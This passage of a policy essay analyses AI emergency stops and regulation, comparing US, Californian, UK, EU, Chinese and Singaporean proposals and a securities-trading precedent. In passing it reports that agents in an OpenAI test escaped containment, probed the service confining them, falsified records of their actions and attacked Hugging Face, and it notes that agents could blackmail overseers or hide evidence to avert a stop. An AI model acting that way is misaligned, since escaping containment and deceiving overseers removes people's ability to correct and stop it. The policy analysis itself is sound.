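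An agent behind such a barrier could still interfere with the stop by influencing the people who decide whether to use it. It could blackmail them, but hiding evidence of its actions would be simpler. During OpenAI's July test, agents tried to falsify records of what they had done. If they had succeeded, the people in charge of the stop might have seen no reason to use it.

### Who can order a stop

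A company may be reluctant to use an emergency stop it has built, because halting a popular product costs money and embarrasses the company. This is the main argument for letting governments order a stop. Lawmakers have proposed several versions of this power since 2024, which differ most importantly in what has to happen before the government can act.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. This duty would have covered only models that a developer directly controlled, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor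 every year from 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He worried about stifling innovation and pointed out that smaller models, which the bill exempted, could be dangerous too. In his veto message, quoted in R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction*, he objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. The next year's bill, SB 53, was milder. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of one draft, developers would have had to disclose whether they kept the ability to shut a model down, but would not have had to keep it.

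In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a national requirement in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would cover companies that operated such a system, offered it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

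The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model's computation, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures when writing the detailed rules, such as throttling, disabling one ability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't expressly list revoking an agent's credentials or recalling what it has already sent.

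Under Representatives Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill, the Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A system's dangerous abilities alone would not be enough. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which makes it sound as if the Secretary could act earlier than the bill allows.

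An incident can be unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, but it need not involve any damage. It also counts as an incident if a system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides an action or ability from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend (a "loss-of-control scenario"). Read literally, hiding an action could include an agent writing one false log entry. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over one false entry, but the definition leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgement.

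The definition is also too narrow because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. The government could argue that the test ended once they reached the internet, but OpenAI could dispute that. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anything outside the test environment.

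A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance through an audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

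The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher figure is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, so it should deter a small covered company more than a very large one. The Indian Express reported that the bill had stalled by September.

Newsom returned to the idea that month in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order asked state agencies to consult experts and, by 16 November, recommend changes to the law, including whether it should require a kill switch for the most advanced models.

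The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that the state could do so on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Developers could challenge an order and seek a temporary injunction, but the order would take effect immediately. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use the power when a company refused to contain its system.

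California's trigger therefore applies earlier than the federal one in the most important case, when a disaster hasn't happened yet. Its weakness is that officials have to predict a catastrophe, which existing state law defines as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A developer would probably dispute the prediction, and the state would need good information to defend it.

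Incident reports may reach officials too late for emergency powers to be of much use. The federal bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is also California's limit for critical incidents. The California report recommends shortening the limit to 48 hours, which is much better, but an attack that takes two days could be over before officials learn of it.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* in late November that Newsom had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing discussion of independent evaluation, but didn't mention the shutdown power in the statement CalMatters quotes.

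### Why the UK government refused

British MPs proposed a broader power in May 2026, as an amendment to a cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres as well as AI systems if they posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported the plan. The government would have given operators as much notice as possible, and they could have challenged the decision in the High Court. Notice is fair to operators, but in an emergency there might be no time to give it.

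In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords. He argued that the government had no clear legal authority to direct an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. The government also said that companies were responsible for developing their products safely.

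If a model running in Virginia attacked a British hospital, ministers could cut off British users, including the people defending the hospital, while the attack continued. This is a strong objection to relying on a British switch for protection against foreign models. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports a related concern that British companies would still depend on foreign technology.

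The objection is much weaker against the power Sobel wanted, which applied to data centres in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that the government needed it in case someone used a British data centre for an attack or to develop superintelligent AI. Other countries can't easily shut down a building in Britain, so the existence of similar buildings abroad is no reason for Britain to lack the power. The government might have had better reasons, such as the cost to data centres or the risk of misuse, but its statement didn't give them.

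On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and more detailed rules would follow. Learning from past incidents is useful, but it doesn't replace the ability to stop one in progress.

### The stop button in European law

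Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the person overseeing a system can stop it without waiting for a government order. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or that control parts of critical infrastructure. Providers will have to design these systems so that their overseers can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt "in a safe state".

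The need to leave the system in a safe state is easy to overlook. Cutting the power to a program that has just opened a valve in a water plant would leave the valve open. A safe stop would first close the valve, or hand control to a person or a simpler program. For the invoice agent, a safe state might mean that no payment is half-finished and that staff can see which invoices still need attention.

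An overseer at the retailer could use such a button much sooner than a minister could issue an order, and would not have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent. But the button stops only the retailer's use of the system. If the fault is in the underlying model, the same thing may be happening at many other companies, and only the developer can stop the model everywhere at once. The European provision also covers only high-risk uses, and an ordinary invoice agent would probably not be one.

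These approaches would work better together. The person closest to the work can act on weak evidence because her stopping it affects little else. The developer can halt the model after seeing a pattern across customers, and a government can step in if the developer won't. None of the proposals described here covers all three steps.

### Testing the stop and starting again

A company that has never used its emergency stop doesn't know whether it works. Newsom's order asked about having an independent organisation verify a kill switch "on an ongoing basis", and the resulting report recommends that developers demonstrate they can shut their models down. Sobel's amendment would have required data centres to hold regular emergency exercises. The US bill doesn't require routine tests. The government would have to check compliance after an order, when a defect in the stop could already have caused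 harm.

A useful drill would measure more than whether the agent stops. Testers could record the time between the alarm and the agent's last action, then check whether any of its credentials still work and how many of its messages staff recalled from other systems. They could also start an extra copy of the agent without telling the staff, to see whether anyone finds it. This test matters most, because a drill on a known list of machines can't reveal that the list is incomplete.

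It also matters who does the testing. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The California report suggests that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own, and that the state should license auditors and be able to revoke their licences. This would reduce the pressure, but a small group of qualified auditors would still deal repeatedly with the same few companies.

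Restarting a system deserves as much care as stopping it. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI repaired its package service and resumed testing without realizing that its own agents had caused the damage. A better rule would be to keep a system suspended until someone can explain the incident and has tried to reproduce it against the repaired barrier.

Under Sobel's amendment, data centres would have had to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before resuming operations. Under California's report, officials would lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, then investigate and update the state's safety guidance. Lifting the order before the investigation limits disruption to the developer, but the danger may return if nobody has found its cause. The US bill sets no conditions for lifting an order, so a company's only formal way to end one would be to appeal.

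### Guarding the switch against misuse

Anyone who can stop an AI system can also disrupt everyone who relies on it. The Indian Express reports concerns that hackers could take over a kill switch, a risk experts have also warned about with similar mechanisms in phones and internet infrastructure. A criminal who controlled the kill switch for a hospital's AI system could demand a ransom to keep the system running.

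Requiring several people to approve each stop would make misuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency. A reasonable compromise is to require stricter approval for stops that would cause more disruption. Any employee of a retailer could pause an agent that processes invoices, since a mistaken pause would lose only an hour's work. Shutting down a model for millions of users might require two senior people with separate physical keys. The developer should also keep the ability to restart separate from the ability to stop, so that an intruder who gains one doesn't automatically gain the other.

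Government misuse is harder to prevent with keys. The US government's restriction of Fable 5 in June formally concerned exports, but it worked as a shutdown order and came without an explanation. Even the federal bill would be an improvement, since it would require an incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. California's proposal would also require the least restrictive measure.

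Neither would fully protect a company that had annoyed the government, because an order would take effect before a court reviewed it. That seems unavoidable, since waiting for a court would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop. It would help if orders expired after a short period, such as seven days, unless a judge renewed them, because officials would then have to produce their evidence quickly.

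### Objections to relying on stops

The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. One reason is that AI companies spread their systems across many data centres, with backups designed to keep work going when one fails, so there is no single point at which to shut a system down.

The objection is right that a distributed system has no single plug to pull, but its developer controls it through software that can stop the system as well as run it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on the day it received the government's letter. The objection is much stronger for agents that have spread to computers their developer doesn't control, because the developer's software can't stop them there.

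Some people would therefore build the stop into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would cut off a rogue system's computing power. Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip. Redesigning chips could take years, and older ones would remain in use. A central switch for the world's AI chips would also be a more tempting target than any other switch discussed here.

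An emergency stop could also cause an emergency. If a power grid or a payment system depends on a model, shutting the model down might do more harm than leaving it running, and could leave the service open to attack. TechRepublic raises the same concern for businesses. The US bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Its list of possible measures includes switching to a backup or an earlier version.

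Anthropic already sends some of Fable 5's requests to an older model, so switching models quickly is possible in at least some products. But the older model may share the fault, and staff may have forgotten how to do the work without any AI. An organisation that can't manage without its model for an afternoon is vulnerable to accidental outages even if no government ever orders a stop. Regular drills would reveal this dependence before an emergency does. They would also lower *C*, the cost of stopping, which would make it reasonable to stop earlier.

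No reply fully answers the objection about open-weight models, because the developer can't stop the copies and a government often can't find their owners. SB 1047 applied only to models under the developer's direct control, which was fair to developers but did not cover the copies. The US bill would probably not cover a company that only publishes a model and earns little from it, though the Secretary would have to consider how a model's parameters are made available when updating the definitions. A large cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could be covered if it earned enough from it. Powers over data centres, like those Sobel proposed, could also reach big clusters regardless of who developed the model. None of these measures would reach a criminal running a copy on a few processors at home.

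The most general objection is that a kill switch gives false reassurance. A company might release a more dangerous model, or a legislature might drop other safeguards, because people believe that someone can turn the system off. Axios reported that President Trump, when asked about the danger, said "we always have something to stop them". The existence of a stop matters less than what it can reach and how quickly, and a public statement that a model "has a kill switch" includes neither detail.

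This is a good reason to publish drill results, including failures, but it doesn't justify having no stop. For a model on its developer's own servers, keeping the ability to halt it takes few resources, and without it every other response would be slower. It would be a mistake to treat the stop as a reason to loosen the authorised space, because an agent that gets out of that space is the one people are least likely to be able to stop.

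## How the choice shapes regulation

The kill-switch proposals differ most in what has to happen before a government can act. Any law limiting AI has to specify this, along with what it regulates, who must comply, what counts as proof of compliance, and what the authorities can do after a breach. Legislators who favour capability restraint will tend to settle all five differently from those who rely on controllability.

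### Five choices in any law

A law can regulate things other than the model itself. Goemans and colleagues list the systems that companies build on models, the organisations that provide them, the delegation of work to agents, and the cloud services that run them. No single organisation controls all of these. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain that runs from the model through computing power and applications to deployment, often across borders. It recommends that several partly independent bodies each use the power they have and watch one another.

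Suppose a legislature wants to prevent AI from breaking into computers without permission. Under a capability-based law, a developer whose model breaks into computers in official tests must keep that ability from the general public. Under a space-based law, anyone who runs an agent with that ability must confine the agent to computers they own or have written permission to test.

| | Capability-based law | Space-based law |
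|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | The model | The deployment: an agent, its permissions and the systems it can reach |
| What triggers a duty | A test result, or training compute as a proxy for one | Connecting the agent to a system it could harm |
| Who must comply | The developer | The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent |
| What counts as proof | Tests of the model's abilities, and attempts to bypass its refusals | Lists of permissions, firewall settings, logs and drills of the emergency stop |
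| What the authorities can do | Order changes to the model, or restrict or withdraw it | Revoke a permission, suspend the agent or order repairs |

Laws often combine the two approaches. For example, a legislature could use a capability test to decide which agents need an authorised space, then make the operator responsible for building it.

### The server-testing agent under both laws

The retailer's engineer wants an agent to find a flaw in the company's server and prove it by breaking in. Under the capability-based law, the developer has tested the model, found that it can do this, and trained it to refuse. It will refuse the engineer too, unless the law lets the developer make exceptions for verified users. If she gets an exception but mistypes the server's address, the agent may break into a stranger's computer. The developer has still complied, and the law gives the retailer no duties,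 so the stranger has to rely on ordinary laws about computer crime and negligence.

Under this law, the authorities can restrict a model if someone finds a way past its refusals, but that takes it away from everyone who was using it properly, as happened with Fable 5.

Under the space-based law, the developer can sell the engineer the full ability. The retailer must restrict the agent to the one server, keep logs, and show an inspector that the firewall blocks every other connection. A retailer that never set up the firewall has broken the law even if its agent has done no damage. The authorities can suspend that agent without affecting anyone else's.

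The law limiting where models may act does little to stop a thief who runs an open-weight model at home, because he is already breaking the law against hacking into other people's computers. The law limiting what models can do might stop him, but only if it applied before the developer published the model and the developer managed to leave out the hacking skills.

The space-based law covers developers' own tests better. The research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a law triggered by release would not have covered it. Under the space-based law, OpenAI would have been an operator, like the retailer. When its agents wrongly gained internet access in late May, that would have been a breach, weeks before they attacked anyone.

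It can be hard to tell who the operator is. The engineer gives the instructions, the developer's computers run the model, and a third company may have built the agent. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) compares leaving the final decision to the model's provider with leaving it to the organisation that deploys the model, in cases where an AI's action can change a working system, disclose information or commit an organisation to something. In the server case the retailer seems the better choice, since it knows which servers it owns. But the provider can see the same misuse across many customers. A sensible law would therefore give each the duty it can perform and define those duties clearly, because otherwise each could blame the other.

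### Two kinds of duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches some duties to powerful models and others to particular uses of AI. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can change this figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

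A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model does not present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data hardly changes how much computing the training takes, so the filtered model would still exceed the threshold. To escape the duties, its developer would have to show that the model poses no other systemic risk either. The trigger therefore gives developers little reward for leaving out a single dangerous ability.

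*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The provider doesn't have to reduce any of the model's abilities and could instead mitigate the risk with refusals, verified-user access or containment. Under the Act, a model's capability triggers the duties, but the company largely chooses how to limit the model.

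Until the EU publishes a formal standard, providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Those that don't follow one have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

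These duties leave two gaps. First, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI's prototype might therefore have fallen outside Article 55, although the older released model that played a small part in the attack would have been covered. Second, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically take on the provider's duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This spares the retailer much paperwork, but a modification could make a model more dangerous without giving anyone new duties.

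The duties triggered by use fall partly on "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. They apply to high-risk uses such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, or helping to run critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed could create a serious risk must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities. These duties apply regardless of training compute, so they cover a small program that ranks job applicants but not a far more capable model that writes advertisements.

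As of December 2026, these use-based duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards, which companies needed in order to know how to prove compliance. The model duties stayed on schedule, perhaps because it is easier to agree on what a few developers should do than on what counts as adequate oversight in schools, banks and police stations.

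Even after 2027, Article 26 would probably not apply to the agent that tests the retailer's server, because testing a shop's website is not on the list of high-risk uses. The list is based on what a system is for rather than what it can reach. An agent with access to a company's bank account might need no authorised space under the Act, so the Act's use-based duties only loosely resemble a law based on authorised spaces.

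A new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, is closer to capability restraint. It covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. Holding providers responsible for a system's abilities and weak safeguards, but deployers only for deliberate misuse, makes sense where the output is itself the harm, as with the microbe.

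### American state laws and federal requests

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, also uses training compute to determine which developers it covers. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

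Compliance with SB 53 therefore depends mainly on whether a company did what it promised. A company could satisfy the law with a framework built around refusals or one built around containment, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. However, SB 53 handles unreleased models better than the EU's definition does, because it requires larger developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

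New York's RAISE Act applies to a similar group of developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both laws regulate developers because of the models they build, so neither would govern how the retailer confines its agent.

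At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Hogue-Spears notes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only on 9 July, after more testing. A White House official said that OpenAI had not needed permission. A company can't look up what triggers such a request or what evidence would satisfy the government, but what happened to Fable 5 gives it good reason to comply.

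### China, Singapore and the Five Eyes

China's binding Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, instead regulate generative AI services offered to the public and exclude research and internal tools. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" needs a government security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities before the service opens. By April 2025 the authorities had 346 generative AI services on file.

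The "capabilities" in this law are the service's power to influence the public, and much of the assessment concerns political content. The law is neither capability-based nor space-based in the senses used here. An agent that the retailer used only on its own server would be exempt as an internal tool, even if it were very good at hacking.

Hogue-Spears thinks that China could easily extend the filing system to dangerous abilities, since it would only need new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must provide. The legal framework does exist, but the standards may be hard to write, given how long the UK AI Security Institute needed to build Zero Energy. Observers also disagree about what Chinese models can already do. Hogue-Spears wrote that no Chinese company had released a model comparable to Mythos, while *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*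 (2026), from the American security think tank FDD, reports that Z.ai had deployed products with similar capabilities. A regulator using a capability trigger would have to settle such disagreements before it could act.

FDD also describes talks between China's commerce ministry and several AI companies about export controls. Weaker models would need a simple licence, while more capable ones would need closer control and monitoring. Such a rule would be based on capability and would bind the company, but in July it was only under consideration.

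China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers control more directly. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (Zheng, 2026), a commentary on how China and the United States could prevent loss of control, reports that the risks listed in version 3.0 include models that obtain resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators or break out of isolation. According to the commentary, version 3.0 grades risk by the use, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of deployment, and leaves room for low-risk experiments. Combining these factors is sensible because a mistake by a mediocre system used in every hospital may matter more than one by a clever system used in a single office. However, version 2.0 was nonbinding guidance, and version 3.0 presumably is too.

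Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its media and communications regulator published in January 2026, best fits the table's space-based column. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks for agents, limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data, and decide in advance which steps need human approval. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

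The guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) is also voluntary. Its recommendations on least privilege and human approval address the retailer's problems far better than the EU's model duties do, but the retailer can ignore them without penalty.

The binding rules in force in December 2026 therefore mostly regulate powerful models and public services, while the most detailed rules about what agents may access are voluntary. Governments can give voluntary rules some force without passing a law. *Who Can Say No?* suggests writing questions about control into public procurement, so that suppliers that can't answer them can't sell to the state. A court could also use the voluntary rules to judge whether a company had been negligent. Both approaches would have the most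 effect on well-run companies with government contracts and the least on careless companies that haven't been sued.

### A precedent from securities trading

Financial regulators have long had to deal with fast programs whose inner workings they can't inspect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010, after some brokers had let customers' trading programs send orders to an exchange with no checks on the way. The rule binds the broker. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must check that:

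- the order would not take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price and size are reasonable, and it does not look like an accidental duplicate;
- the customer is allowed to trade that security, and the order meets any other legal conditions that apply before entry;
- the person or account sending it has authorisation.

The broker must generally control these checks itself, so that a customer can't switch them off. It must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they meet the rule. The broker doesn't need to know how a program works or why it places an order to buy a share.

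Writing in Mint, R. Martin Chavez, a former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, recommends the same approach for AI. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex program is correct, and that open models have spread beyond the reach of laws about models. He therefore wants regulators to set standards for the points where AI systems connect to financial markets, health care, infrastructure and other sensitive areas. He compares this with nineteenth-century railways, which he thinks became safe because people managed the junctions rather than each train.

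Chavez sits on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which would benefit if duties moved from developers to other people. He may still be right, but he gives no evidence for his claim that governing points of contact has worked better than the alternatives. The best-known failure under the Market Access Rule suggests some caution. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million the next year for inadequate checks. The rule was already in force, but the regulator discovered the breach only when the checks failed.

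The analogy with AI is also imperfect because an AI agent's actions can be harder to check than an order to buy shares. An order has a few standard fields, such as price and quantity, so a broker can check it with simple arithmetic. A change to a computer program has no such fields, and a harmful change may look ordinary. McCann's structured requests would make an agent's actions more like orders, but developers would need to rebuild most existing agent software to use them.

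Every order for an American stock exchange also has to go through a registered broker. An agent on the open internet can reach other computers in many ways, and the person running it needs no licence. An ordinary trading program doesn't search its broker's systems for flaws either, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in the service that was supposed to contain them.

A capital limit caps financial losses, but knowledge has no equivalent limit. Chavez concedes that rules at points of contact could not manage a chatbot that manipulates people or an AI that designs a biological weapon. He would prepare for these risks with simulations, much as the US Federal Reserve makes banks test whether they could survive a severe recession.

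The precedent fits best where a narrow gateway already exists. Banks could check the amount, payee and authorisation of every payment an agent orders, and hospitals could run similar checks on prescriptions. A law requiring such checks would bind the owner of the sensitive system rather than everyone who might run an agent. It would also protect the owner against an unregulated open-weight model, because a thief's agent would have to pass the same checks. The retailer's server has no such gateway, because its website must be open to visitors and attackers can reach it by the same route as customers.

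### Who can enforce what

If different gateways have different owners, someone has to decide who handles which problem. Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, computer scientists at Anglia Ruskin University, have proposed dividing AI governance into "Four As", according to The Brighter Side of News article *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges*. They think people who argue over whether to slow AI down combine problems that need separate answers.

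Prakash and van der Linde assign four questions to different parties. Developers are responsible for action, which is whether people keep effective control over what a system does. Regulators handle access, or who may use a dangerous ability. The institution that deploys an AI must settle authority, meaning which decisions people may hand over to it, such as the choice of a medical treatment. Governments decide allocation, which covers who gets the benefits, burdens and power.

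They use an independence test to show that these problems are separate, checking whether completely solving one would make the others disappear. Perfect control over a hacking agent would not settle who may use it. If only approved engineers could use it, someone would still have to decide whether it may shut down part of a power grid without asking. Even if every such decision were reasonable, one company could still end up owning all the agents.

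The test helps catch safeguards that solve the wrong problem, which Prakash and van der Linde call governance mismatch. If a regulator worries about criminals using a model, an emergency stop on the retailer's copy doesn't help. Prakash and van der Linde also warn that solving one problem can worsen another, as when a developer restricts access to prevent misuse and gains power over everyone who needs the model.

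By this standard, they find the White House Accord on Super Intelligence too narrow. The accord is a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal monitoring, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards, and nearly all of these measures concern action. The criticism describes the accord accurately, but an agreement about one problem is still useful if nobody mistakes it for a solution to the rest.

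The framework's categories are more convincing than its choice of who should enforce each one. As the invoice agent shows, developers alone can't control an agent's actions when the retailer owns the firewall and issues the keys. Developers also mostly control access at present, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide whom to approve. Prakash and van der Linde could reply that regulators should take over these decisions, but then the framework describes who should enforce a rule rather than who can.

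The Four As also have no obvious place for leaving an ability out of a model. It fits awkwardly under access, as a rule that nobody gets access, because the people who make that decision work on training data, and the evidence for it is a test of the model rather than a list of approved users. A legislator who used only the four categories might overlook the one limit that remains after a developer publishes a model's parameters.

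No institution has yet tried the framework, which is meant to organise questions rather than rank dangers. It works well as a checklist for a draft law. Applying it to the space-based law above, for example, shows that the law covers action and, in part, authority, but still allows anyone with a good firewall to have the most dangerous model available.

### What each kind of law costs

A capability-based law is relatively cheap to supervise because only a few companies train the most powerful models, and a regulator could visit all of them every year. The main expense is gathering evidence, because the authorities would have to keep paying for new tests of the models and their refusals.

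The developer also produces most of this evidence. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that every current approach depends on the cooperation of the company it is supposed to govern. Financial auditors and drug regulators, by contrast, examine the inside of the business. Sawaf proposes that an independent body run a "judgment layer" outside the AI system but connected to it, to monitor and judge the system's actions as they happen.

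This criticism applies well to SB 53, under which companies largely choose the promises they have to keep, but less well to the EU, where the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to do so. Sawaf is also too strict in insisting that an approach fails altogether unless it covers every threat, from a chatbot's bad advice to an AI acting on its own. A bank's payment check is worth having even though it does nothing about biological weapons. His outside layer would also have drawbacks, since it would have access to a great deal of private data and be an attractive target for attack.

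Laws that limit where AI models may act give inspectors something fairly concrete to check, such as whether a firewall blocks a forbidden address, but there are far more places to inspect than under laws that limit capabilities. Suppose 100,000 companies in a country run agents that need an authorised space, and inspectors can examine 500 a year. Each company can then expect a visit once every 200 years. If skipping the controls saves a company $20,000 a year, and inspections are the only way to get caught, the fine would have to exceed $20,000 × 200, or $4 million, to make compliance worthwhile, which is more than a small retailer could pay.

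These figures are invented, and many companies would build barriers anyway to protect themselves. But the calculation suggests that a legislature shouldn't rely on random inspections. It could require companies to report incidents, make them liable for damage, or let them rent a pre-inspected space from a cloud provider. The last option would cut the number of inspections from thousands to a few dozen, but it would also give the large cloud companies even more influence.

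Space-based laws also miss unregistered copies and may exempt many of the people who run them. The AI Act's deployer duties do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on banned practices or transparency. These exemptions are reasonable for hobbyists, whom no authority could inspect anyway, but they may leave a careless individual with no duty to confine a capable agent until it harms someone.

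Inspectors who check one deployment at a time could also miss dangers that arise from many deployments together. Goemans and colleagues warn that if most companies use the same few models, a subtle flaw will appear everywhere at once. Agents that work in connected systems such as financial markets might also set off a chain of failures. Each company could pass inspection and still contribute to the problem. Under a capability-based law, developers' tests might catch the shared flaw if they were good enough, but they would not make the chain of failures any easier to predict, because it depends on how people connect the agents.

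### Wider permissions for stronger proof of control

A legislature could combine the two approaches by giving operators wider permissions when they provide stronger proof that they can control their agents. The retailer might only have to keep logs and show that a test copy of its server is isolated before letting an agent attack that copy. Before using the agent on the live server, it would also have to show that the firewall blocks every other target, that staff can stop the agent within a few minutes, and that they can restore the website from a backup. A security company that wanted to test many clients' servers would have to let outside inspectors try to make its agent leave the authorised space, and might also have to carry insurance.

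Unlike a ban on an ability, such a law rewards investment in control. After an incident, the authorities could respond proportionately by moving an operator back to narrower permissions until it had repaired the fault, without recalling the model. Most small companies would face few demands, because they would never ask for the widest permissions.

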